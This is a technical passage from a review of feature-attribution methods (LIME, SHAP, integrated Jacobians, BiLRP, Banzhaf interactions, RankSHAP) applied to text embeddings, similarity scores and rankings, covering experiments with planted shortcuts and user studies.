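These vectors need not correspond to separate concepts. Suppose the first CV consists of the single word "midwife", and an empty text has the embedding (0, 0). The word's vector is then (1.6, 0.8), the same as the CV's embedding, so it combines care work and female. If the CV instead reads "she nurses", and the two words contribute independently, "she" might get (0.6, 0.8), exactly the direction the engineer wants. The explanation gives no way to tell whether a word's vector isolates one concept or combines several. A CV with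 300 distinct words gets 300 vectors, the next CV gets another set, and the same word can have a different vector in each.

### Pooling attributions over many texts

Looking for shared patterns in attributions from thousands of texts can recover the example's three lines before the rotation, but not after it. With weights of (1, 1) and a zero baseline, each coordinate's attribution equals the coordinate itself, so a table of attributions for many CVs is a table of their embeddings. After the rotation, the second coordinate's weight is zero, so its attribution is zero for every CV. The other column contains only the score, and no factorisation can recover three directions from that one column.

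Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, avoid this by pooling more than attributions. For each image they record a, the activations at a hidden layer, and c, a vector that describes how the output responds to small changes in those activations. If the columns of a matrix U span a subspace, its relevance to the prediction is

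R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)

One method finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. The other splits the layer into several orthogonal subspaces, favouring splits in which each subspace has high relevance for some of the images. The projections of the activations onto these subspaces add up to the original activations, so the model's decisions stay the same.

Chormai and colleagues tried the second method on VGG16, an image classifier known to recognise cartons partly by the Chinese watermarks on many carton photographs. One of four subspaces responded to the watermark. They then added watermarks to a quarter of the test images that did not show cartons, which lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the subspace's relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points, while retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks recovered 4.8.

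This is evidence that pooled explanations can help remove an unwanted feature, although the correction adjusts one class score and does not change the activations. The subspace also held contributions unrelated to the watermark, so Chormai and colleagues subtracted only the part of its relevance that exceeded the average for carton images. A person had to look at heatmaps to identify which subspace corresponded to the watermark.

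The directions in this case come from activations across thousands of image locations, the model's responses, a chosen number of subspaces, and the requirement of right angles. That requirement would be a problem in the example, where "female" is not at right angles to either of the other concepts. Another problem is that a linear classifier on a finished embedding has the same response c for every text, namely its weight vector w. The first method then depends only on w and the average embedding, and if that average is zero, the method does not favor any direction. Any separation of the concepts has to come from how the embeddings are distributed.

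### Coordinates that already have meanings

The argument so far doesn't apply to every model. If no CV in the example ever expressed gender, the two coordinates would be care work and seniority, and attributions of 1.6 and 0.8 would be correct. Setting one coordinate to zero would then remove one concept without changing the other. TF-IDF vectors, which have one coordinate per dictionary word, are a practical example. For embeddings, the axes that Yamagiwa and colleagues obtained through independent component analysis partly separate concepts in this way.

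De Mijolla and colleagues used the Fourier transform to rewrite pictures as sums of wave patterns. Each coordinate stands for the same fineness of detail in every picture, and the conversion can be reversed exactly. They compared two classifiers of small photographs, one of which had been trained to resist adversarial changes (alterations too slight for people to notice). Shapley values over the wave patterns showed that the ordinary classifier relied on fine detail and the adversarially trained one on coarse shapes. An engineer could act on this by filtering out the fine detail, but no formula like the Fourier transform exists for the gender expressed in a CV.

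Attributions can be unclear even when the coordinates are meaningful. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a function of two correlated inputs, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. With conditional expectation as the value function, the SHAP value of x₁ includes the squares of both inputs, although neither square appears in the function. An engineer needs only the axis, not the attribution, to set a meaningful coordinate to zero, but may choose the wrong coordinate if guided by attributions.

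## Controlled experiments and user studies with known answers

We can only check whether an attribution is right if we know what the model relies on, and for a trained network we usually don't. Researchers therefore either explain a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, or plant a cue in the training data. For example, an experimenter could add an invented word to every training CV marked "hire" and then train a model on those data. If adding the word to a rejected CV changes the model's decision to "hire", the model relies on that word, and a good explanation should rank it first. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task is called a shortcut, or a spurious cue.

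Some of these experiments check whether the cue appears in the explanation. Others check whether a person who sees the explanation notices that something is wrong with the model, which is a harder test.

### The 2016 studies of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on readable models. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews, and ensured that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME then listed ten words to explain the prediction for each test review. On average, the list contained over 90 per cent of the words the model had used, a proportion called recall. A simpler method, which removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed, did much worse on the trees, because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output. Recall does not measure false entries, so if a model used four words, a list of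 ten can have perfect recall and still include six that made no difference.

Those models had a separate input for each word. Another test included an embedding-based classifier, the random forest that received the average of a review's word embeddings. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, removed them from each review and recorded whether the prediction changed. A simulated user then guessed the outcome from the explanation alone, by removing the same features from LIME's surrogate. Guesses based on LIME were more accurate than those based on three alternatives for every classifier tested, including the forest. This is good evidence that LIME can be used to predict the effect of removing words, even when the model computes with embeddings. Predicting the effect of deletions is also the task that suits LIME best, since LIME fits its surrogate to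 deletions.

The best-known study with people used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to be bad. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to recognise snow. The participants, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first saw ten of its predictions. Two were wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. After the participants saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

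No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The two mistakes also hinted strongly at snow, and 12 people had thought of it before seeing any explanation. Snow is easy to see and name, and it fills whole patches of a picture, which are the units LIME scores.

The study closest to what an engineer wants is about removing words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages but only 57 per cent of web pages about the same two subjects. LIME's explanations showed that accuracy fell because the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

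Ribeiro and colleagues asked ten crowd workers without expertise in machine learning to each read ten messages with ten-word explanations and mark words that the classifier should not use. They retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked, and showed each new version to five more people for a second round. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Each sequence of three rounds removed about 200 words on average when the software chose messages whose explanations covered many important words, and 157 when it chose messages at random. The retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen, and each sequence took less than 11 minutes of human work.

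The removal worked because the explained words were the model's own inputs. The classifier received one value for each word, so crossing out "Posting" in an explanation identified an input the engineers could remove. Retraining then fitted new weights to the remaining words. Several rounds were useful because a classifier retrained without one shortcut may learn another. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers, for example, the classifier learned to use the names of frequent posters.

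An embedding-based classifier has no separate input for the word "Posting", but an engineer can still delete the word from every text, compute new embeddings and retrain the classifier. That may be enough for a header word, but not for gender, which many other words convey. The word-removal study provides no evidence about changing the embeddings without retraining anything.

### Shortcuts planted in text

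Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in two kinds of text classifier, BERT and the older LSTM. The texts were sentiment examples of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and toxic and non-toxic Wikipedia comments. The cues were tokens, such as #0 and #1, that did not occur in the original texts. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the third, both tokens are present and their order determines the label.

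Bastings and colleagues enlarged each training set by a fifth by adding examples that contained a cue. To confirm that the models used the cues, they tested the models on new texts whose labels depended only on the cue. Models trained with the cue were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained without it were right half the time, as expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point on average, so a developer who tested only on ordinary texts would not have noticed the shortcut.

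The table shows each method's precision for BERT, meaning the share of planted tokens among the one or two tokens that the method ranks highest. LIME used 3,000 altered texts per explanation and replaced missing words with an "unknown" token. The last column shows results for gradient length, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a token's embedding.

| Planted cue | LIME, short examples | LIME, film reviews | LIME, comments | Gradient length, all three |
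|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Token that counts only beside another | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Two tokens whose order matters | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

LIME almost always found a single planted token. It did less well when two tokens worked together, finding little more than one of the two per comment (0.59). The gradient was better on BERT but unreliable on the LSTM, where it found the single token in only 37 per cent of the comments, while LIME found it in all of them. A developer therefore can't choose a method based on its results with a different model.

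The settings also affected precision. With 100 altered texts instead of 3,000, LIME's precision for ordered pairs in film reviews fell from 0.71 to 0.44. LIME's own software deletes words, which gave lower precision on average than replacing them. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, but they tested Integrated Gradients, which shares SHAP's completeness property. Its precision for ordered pairs in the short examples was 0.71 with mask tokens as the baseline and 0.14 with padding tokens, the fillers that bring texts to equal length. These figures come from a single training run of each model, so small differences may be due to chance.

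Even a method with a perfect score would not explain the rule, because a developer could not tell from a list with #0 and #1 at the top that their order decides the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that importance scores do not reveal a model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

### When users don't know what to look for

In one of the 2016 simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. Their simulated user recognised each of these features as suspect as soon as it appeared in an explanation, but a real user may not know which features are suspect.

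Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to the training images of one class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if no more than 10 per cent did.

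Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients but not LIME or SHAP. When an image contained the tag, the attributions highlighted it if the model relied on it, and often even if the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, they scored each attribution map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for a model that used the tag and 0.77 for one that did not. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

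In a study with 200 people, participants decided whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group that the model might rely on spurious cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median answers for a model that did rely on one:

| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
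|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a gradient attribution | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, a concept method | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since influential training images also lowered the median rating for a sound model from 4 to 3 among people who had received no warning.

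Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) needs example images of a concept, such as stripes. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal activations for those examples from its activations for random images, which gives a concept direction. It then measures how often moving along that direction would raise a class score. The one method that led people to reject the model therefore used a direction instead of scores for parts of the input. But TCAV is of little help to a user who doesn't already suspect a particular concept, because someone has to choose the concept and collect the examples.

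*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect cues the user does not know about, and it proposes a score for comparing different types of explainers in such cases. The results of Adebayo and colleagues also don't carry over directly to LIME and SHAP, because a list of weighted words can be easier to read than a heatmap. The crowd workers who removed "Posting" had no warning about headers, but they could see that the word had nothing to do with religion. In a CV, however, "captain" or "volunteer" could stand in for gender without looking out of place.

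### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues are easier to find than many natural ones. Bastings and colleagues chose tokens as cues partly because explanation methods for text assign scores to tokens. Each invented token has no other use and completely determines the label, either alone or with its partner. Gender in a CV has none of these advantages. It is spread over many words and may be correlated with experience that a recruiter has good reason to consider. A method could therefore find #0 in 98 per cent of texts and still miss gender, but one that can't find #0 is unlikely to do better with gender.

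Planting a cue also changes the model. BERT was trained on #0 only in texts where Bastings and colleagues had inserted it, while an embedding model has been trained on "women's" in many contexts and may represent it quite differently. The test also works only because the correct answer is simple. If a model relies slightly on gender and mostly on experience, the experimenter has no agreed set of correct attributions to compare with.

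For natural shortcuts, researchers have to suspect a shortcut and then test for it by changing the input. In the master's thesis *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Politecnico di Torino, 2025), Marmello did this with two classifiers built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. One identifies the programming language of a piece of code with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. The other classifies web requests by type of attack and is much less accurate.

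LIME and SHAP were useful for single texts. They suggested that the code classifier relies on keywords, so Marmello wrote a Python function with a variable called "end", which is a keyword in Ruby. Both methods then gave "end" as the main reason for the Ruby score. In one web request, both methods found that the word "filename" pushed the other classifier towards the wrong type of attack, and deleting the word changed the prediction. Attributions are most useful for suggesting experiments like these, which then provide the evidence.

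Averages over many texts were less helpful. Marmello averaged each word's attributions over 360 code samples to find out what the classifier relies on in general. The highest-ranked words were mostly ones that happened to appear in a few samples, such as "scores" for Python. The keywords that had dominated the short, hand-written examples were mostly missing from LIME's lists and only a little more common in SHAP's.

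Marmello also tried two methods that examine the model's internals. TCAV did not work well on text, where inputs vary in length. Most of its concept directions did not differ significantly from random ones, and the few that did responded to the wrong tokens. The direction for code comments, for instance, responded most strongly to tokens that were not in comments.

Sparse autoencoders gave better results. Trained on the classifiers' internal activations, they produced some latents that responded to recognisable groups of tokens, such as "public", "protected" and "private". For each of four latents, Marmello deleted up to 50 of the tokens that activated it most, and compared this with deleting random tokens. Deleting the most activating tokens generally changed more predictions. Marmello considers sparse autoencoders the most effective of the four methods for understanding a model's overall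 behaviour.

The deletion test only weakly supports that ranking. It changes the text, not the latent, so it doesn't show what would happen if an engineer switched the latent off. One latent that seemed to represent "throw" and "raise" also responded to "end" and "def", and deleting those keywords particularly affected the Ruby class. LIME and SHAP had already highlighted both words in the hand-written examples. A fairer test would compare the latent's tokens with an equal number of tokens chosen by LIME or SHAP, since many random tokens matter little to any classifier.

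### How much LIME and SHAP disagree

Marmello's thesis also lists the five words with the highest average attribution under LIME and under SHAP for each of the six programming languages. The two lists have no words in common for any language. LIME ranks "GomegaMatcher" fourth for Go, while SHAP ranks it third for Java.

This overstates the disagreement, because LIME scored whole words while SHAP also scored punctuation and parts of words, and averages for rare words depend on one or two samples. The lists for web requests overlap more. For attacks that inject scripts into web pages, both methods have "alert" and "document" among their top three, and for code execution both have "module" and "debug". These words have high attributions under both methods, so the two may agree more when a classifier depends strongly on a few words.

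In a sentiment example from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of all tokens by gradient length, the lowest by LIME and a middling one by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with praise could find evidence both for and against that suspicion in these scores. The scores differ partly by definition, because gradient length is never negative, while LIME gives negative weights to words that count against a prediction.

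Agreement with another method is a poor substitute for a known answer. The eight-dataset experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues had known answers, and LIME came closer to them than SHAP did on some of the tabular datasets.

### Attributions that move when the prediction does not

SHAP and LIME also disagree because they respond differently to how engineers prepare the data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without changing the forest, Patel then replaced each person's age in its input with the midpoint of an age bin, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with Kernel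 SHAP and LIME, before and after binning.

Patel also measured the noise from random sampling by repeating each explanation of the unbinned data with different random seeds. The table gives the median change in the attribution for age, divided by the median change from noise alone.

| Age bins | SHAP: change relative to noise | LIME: change relative to noise | People whose predicted class changed |
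|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

SHAP's attributions changed by more than the noise in every case, and LIME's clearly did so only with three bins of equal width. A ratio below 1 means that a user who compared two ordinary runs of LIME could not tell the effect of binning from chance, though there may still have been one. Most of the changes were small. The largest shifted age's share of all SHAP attributions by about five percentage points, and its share of LIME's by about one. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were usually the same.

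Users could not have detected these shifts from the forest's performance. Its accuracy measure (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Yet between 45 and 94 per cent of people, depending on the bins, kept the same predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by an amount larger than 95 per cent of the noise measurements. The fit of LIME's surrogate, which Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested showing to users, would not have alerted them either, because it stayed almost constant.

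It would be wrong to conclude that SHAP is less reliable. Patel shows that for Kernel SHAP, binning the input of a fixed model f has exactly the same effect as explaining f for a binned person against a binned background:

SHAP(f ∘ q, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

Here q is the binning step, f ∘ q is the model with that step in front, x is the person and B is the set of background records. SHAP's attributions may have changed because the forest received a different age. They must also sum to the forest's output minus its average, so any change in that difference changes at least one attribution. LIME's intercept can absorb such a change. LIME's attributions may also have been steadier because its linear fit smooths over the steps between bins, or because noise hides a real effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one feature of one dataset and one type of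 model.

Unlike the planted-cue tests, this experiment has no known answer. Patel warns that it measures how much explanations change, not whether they are right, since a method that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

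## Attributing a similarity score between two texts

The classifiers in these experiments received one text or record at a time. A search engine compares two texts, and its users may want to know which words in the query matched which words in the document. One number per word cannot show this because, as Opitz and colleagues point out, the effect of a word depends on the other text.

### Four words and two models

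Suppose a recruiter's query is "retail analyst" and a very short CV reads "shop statistician". If the vector of a text is the sum of its word vectors and the score is the dot product, the score has one term for each pair of words:

(retail + analyst) · (shop + statistician) = retail · shop + retail · statistician + analyst · shop + analyst · statistician

A coarse model might give all four words the vector (1, 0) because they all concern work, so every pair contributes 1. A finer model gives "retail" and "shop" the vector (√2, 0), and "analyst" and "statistician" the vector (0, √2), so the two matching pairs contribute 2 each and the other pairs contribute 0.

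| | Coarse model | Finer model |
|---|---|---|
| "retail" with "shop" | 1 | 2 |
| "retail" with "statistician" | 1 | 0 |
| "analyst" with "shop" | 1 | 0 |
| "analyst" with "statistician" | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity score | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in score without "retail" | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in score without "retail" and "shop" | 3 | 2 |
| Fall in score without "retail" and "statistician" | 3 | 4 |

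A pair's term counts only when both words are present, and each word is equally likely to be added last, so the Shapley formula gives each word half of the term. In both models, the terms for the pairs containing any given word add up to 2, so each word gets 1. LIME also gives the same coefficients for both models if one fits its surrogate to all 16 versions of the two texts, with weights that depend only on how many words remain.

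The models give different scores only when we delete a word from each text. This matters to the recruiter because the coarse model would give the same score to any two-word CV about work. To show this difference, an explanation needs a number for each pair of words, one from each text. Such an explanation is called second-order, while one with a single number per word is first-order.

### Integrated Jacobians

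Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients from one input to two. A Siamese encoder embeds both texts with the same network e, and the score is f(a, b) = e(a) · e(b). The calculation starts from a reference input r, a row of padding tokens as long as the text, and isolates the part of the score that depends on both texts:

f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r)

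The software then turns the padding into the real text in small steps. Each token is a list of numbers inside the model, so it can move along the straight path

x(α) = r + α(a − r)

as α goes from 0 to 1. At each step it computes the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast every coordinate of the embedding changes with every number in the input. The average of these tables over the path is the integrated Jacobian J_a. The other text has its own, J_b. The attribution for number i of one input and number j of the other is

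A_ij = (a − r)_i (J_aᵀ J_b)_ij (b − r)_j

where J_aᵀ J_b multiplies the two tables and adds up the products over the embedding's coordinates. Finally, the software adds up all the entries that belong to the same two tokens. This leaves a matrix with a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other. For the coarse and finer models, with zero vectors as the reference, the matrix would hold exactly the pair contributions listed above.

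The cells of the matrix always add up to the four-term expression, but they add up to the score itself only if the terms with r cancel. Möller and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the padding's embedding from every embedding, which makes the reference's embedding zero. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they use the dot product instead. Both changes alter the model's scores, and the model needs fine-tuning to work well with them.

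Möller and colleagues measured how the adjustment affected performance on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with similarity ratings. Their best adjusted model, S-MPNet, had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the ratings when they compared embeddings by cosine, against 0.876 for the standard version, a loss they consider modest. But the attributions explain the dot product, for which the adjusted model's correlation was only 0.826. A company that wants exact attributions would therefore have to deploy a somewhat worse model or explain a model other than the one it uses.

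According to Opitz and colleagues, a later version gives approximate attributions for any off-the-shelf model, and these correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. But without the adjustment, the reference terms remain. Suppose two texts have a cosine of 0.70, each has a cosine of 0.30 with its padding reference, and the two references have a cosine of 1. The four-term expression is 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 1, or 1.10, so a cell of 0.35 is not half of the 0.70 score.

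Both versions require a lot of computation because the two Jacobians need a backward pass through the network for each coordinate of each embedding. That is 1,536 passes for two embeddings with 768 coordinates each, and integrated Jacobians repeat them at every step of the path.

### What sentence transformers matched

In one example from Möller and colleagues, the matrix links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". This suggests that the model accounted for the negation, but one example is weak evidence. Opitz and colleagues cite a test by Weller and colleagues in which similarity models ranked documents that differed only by a negation. Most search models did no better than a random order.

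Möller and colleagues also looked at 1,000 sentence pairs. The top 5 per cent of token pairs, by size of attribution, added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points required at least 78 per cent of the token pairs. For two sentences of ten tokens each, that means 78 pairs instead of five, so a short list of matched words is not a reliable account of the score.

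Nouns and verbs were especially common among the largest attributions. Thirty-eight per cent of the attributions to the model's eleventh layer were negative. In one sentence pair, for example, "poorly" lowered the similarity score.

These results depend on which layer the score is attributed to. For S-MPNet, attributions to the ninth layer had an error of only about 0.005 with 50 steps. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and for layers closer to the input the error had not begun to converge after 2,500. By the ninth layer, the vector for "good" already contains information from "not", so its row in the matrix does not describe that word alone. At the output layer, 95 per cent of attributions were positive and the negative effect of "poorly" had disappeared. With a RoBERTa model, the score could be attributed to the input tokens themselves, with an error of about 0.01.

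### Relevance propagation for pairs

BiLRP produces a similar matrix without following a path. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the input. The rules for dividing come from a linear approximation of each layer. BiLRP runs this propagation separately for every coordinate of the two embeddings and then multiplies the results.

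Suppose one coordinate is 0.3 for "retail analyst" and 0.5 for "shop statistician", so it adds 0.15 to the dot product. Propagation might divide the 0.3 into 0.2 for "retail" and 0.1 for "analyst", and the 0.5 into 0.4 for "shop" and 0.1 for "statistician". The pair "retail" and "shop" then receives 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, and the other three pairs receive 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. The four scores sum to 0.15. Repeating this for every coordinate and adding the results gives the full matrix.

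Researchers first used BiLRP on images in 2020 and applied it to text encoders in 2024. Opitz and colleagues recommend it for search engines that need ordinary dense embeddings and can't accept restrictions on the model. They recommend the exact version of integrated Jacobians for users who also need to know how far to trust an explanation, because users can measure its error by comparing the sum of the cells with the score.

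### Shapley and Banzhaf interactions

Both of these methods need access to the inside of the network. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, need only its scores. They study encoders such as CLIP, which embeds pictures and captions in the same space. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random selections of image patches and caption tokens, records the cosine similarity v(M) when only the units in M are visible, and fits

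v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ e_{ij}

by least squares. The first sum covers the visible units and the second covers all pairs of them, including pairs within the picture or within the caption. Each unit stays visible with probability p. With p = ½, every selection counts equally and the pair terms are Banzhaf interactions, relatives of the Shapley value. A higher p keeps more of the input visible, so the model receives fewer unnatural inputs.

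FIxLIP saves time because the encoder processes pictures and captions separately. A thousand altered pictures and a thousand altered captions take 2,000 runs and give a million similarity scores. But a picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 possible pairs of patches and tokens, including pairs of the same kind. For inputs of this size, Baniecki and colleagues often score only the pairs among the patches and tokens with the largest first-order attributions. This could miss a patch that matches one word and conflicts with another, since the two effects may cancel in the patch's first-order attribution.

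They also prove that pair values reduce to a single number per unit, eᵢ + p Σ e_{ij}. With p = ½, every word in the four-word example gets half of 2, or 1, in both models. A user can therefore compute first-order values from the pairs but can't recover the pairs from first-order values.

To test whether this loss matters in practice, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet pictures into one and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. Their score is the share of total absolute attribution that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and the patches that show its object, and negative between the word and other patches. Random attributions score 0.25. The table gives averages over 500 inputs.

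| Method | Type | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | First-order | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | First-order | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | Pairs of a word and a patch | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | All pairs | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | All pairs | 0.83 | 0.85 |

First-order methods do reasonably well when the caption names one object, because every important patch must then belong to that object. When the caption names four, they are not much better than chance. The test favours pairwise methods by design. It also assumes that the model matches each word with the right object, so it would penalise an accurate explanation of a model that matches them wrongly.

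In one such case from Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest link is between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the picture containing the word "dollar". A heatmap could have highlighted the patch, but not the word it matched.

XCLIP had the highest score for four objects but did poorly when the researchers deleted units and compared the resulting change in similarity with the explanation. They think this is because XCLIP leaves out single units and pairs within the same input. FIxLIP did much better, although its accuracy fell as the number of units rose. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same framework to a biomedical image–text model.

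### From matched words to directions

Pairwise attribution can show which words matched, which first-order methods cannot. But its units are still words or patches, so it cannot represent a shared style. Opitz and colleagues give the example of two books written in 18th-century British English, and suspect that token attributions for long documents would themselves need further explanation.

The matrix also doesn't show why two words matched. If the CV contains only "midwife", with the vector (1.6, 0.8) as before, and the query is "carer", with the vector (1, 0), the pair contributes 1.6. Gender accounts for 0.6 of this if the "midwife" vector expresses care work and being female, but for none of it if the same vector expresses care work and seniority.

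Integrated Jacobians produce a vector in embedding space for each token, obtained by multiplying J_a by that token's part of a − r. Each cell of the matrix is the dot product of two such vectors. But like a word's vector of SHAP values, each token's vector is specific to one text and can mix several concepts. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the cells unchanged, so the matrix is more stable than attributions to coordinates, but it gives no basis for choosing one set of axes over another.

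A strong link between "women's" in a CV and "nurse" in a query is a good reason to test the model for gender bias, but it does not provide a direction to remove from the other CVs' embeddings.

### Explaining an order instead of a score

Search engine users may care more about the order of the results than about any one score. SHAP and LIME explain a single number, so to explain the order, someone has to choose a number that summarises it.

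*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) uses SHAP to explain Kendall's tau, which is the share of document pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in the opposite order. The software masks the same features in every document, ranks the documents again and computes tau between the new and original rankings. SHAP could also explain another number, such as the change in one document's rank.

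The test used an artificial hiring model with five inputs: skills, experience, grades, university and whether the applicant meets the job requirements. The model multiplies an applicant's score by 0.1 if they don't meet the requirements, unless they graduated from one favoured university. It multiplies the scores of graduates of another university by 0.7.

When all the applicants met the requirements, RankingSHAP correctly gave the requirements input an attribution near zero, because it could not affect their order. Ordinary SHAP, applied to each applicant's score, still gave it a high attribution. RankingSHAP was also the only one of three methods to give the university more weight when the list included a graduate of the disadvantaged university. But the university's attribution also rose in a list of applicants from several countries, where the model legitimately used the university to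 convert grades from different scales, so the attribution alone did not distinguish bias from fair use.

In tests on two public ranking datasets, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features within one rank of their correct positions on average. On the larger dataset, the best adaptation of LIME was off by 13 ranks and ordinary SHAP by 24. Heuss and colleagues computed the correct positions from a much larger sample of the same quantity that RankingSHAP estimates, so the results show that its estimates are accurate but do not test whether tau is the right thing to explain.

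The units in those tests were columns of data. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) instead scores words, deleting them from the query and all the documents at once. It explains NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. When no human relevance ratings are available, it infers relevance from the ranking model's own scores.

The explanations were tested by scoring each document with the summed attributions of the words it contained, counting only the seven words with the largest attributions, and sorting the documents by score. The table gives Kendall's tau between this order and a BERT ranker's own order on web search queries. RankLIME and EXS are adaptations of LIME. RankLIME fits a surrogate to match the model's document order as closely as possible.

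| Explanation method | 10 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Random attributions | 0.12 | −0.12 |

A tau of 0.59 means that about 80 per cent of document pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for a tau of zero. In a study with 30 people, those who saw RankSHAP's attributions ordered five passages with an average tau of 0.56. The average was 0.52 with RankingSHAP's attributions and 0.23 with random ones, so people could do part of the task without any explanation. The BERT ranker reads the query and document together instead of comparing two stored embeddings, so these results may not carry over to embedding search.

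Attribution can also help explain why one result scores higher than another. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) studies models that generate reasoning before they embed a query. It uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each token of that reasoning contributes to the query's similarity to a matching candidate and to a non-matching one. The paper cautions that these attributions alone do not establish that changing a token would determine what the search retrieves.

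### Embeddings without a label or a query

An embedding with no classifier or query has no obvious number to explain. Some methods explain how similar the embedding stays to the original when parts of the input are missing. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the user choose two sets of examples, a corpus (such as X-rays of abnormal bones) and a foil (such as normal or randomly chosen X-rays). The number to explain is then the input's average cosine similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil. Any ordinary attribution method, including Kernel SHAP, can explain it.

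Lin and colleagues tested the method on images by adding or removing the most important pixels and checking how a classifier's probability for the corpus class changed. On bone X-rays, with Integrated Gradients used for attribution, the probability averaged 0.81 as they added pixels, compared with 0.63 when the attributions explained similarity to the original image. On small photographs the figures were 0.39 and 0.40, so the contrast did not always help.

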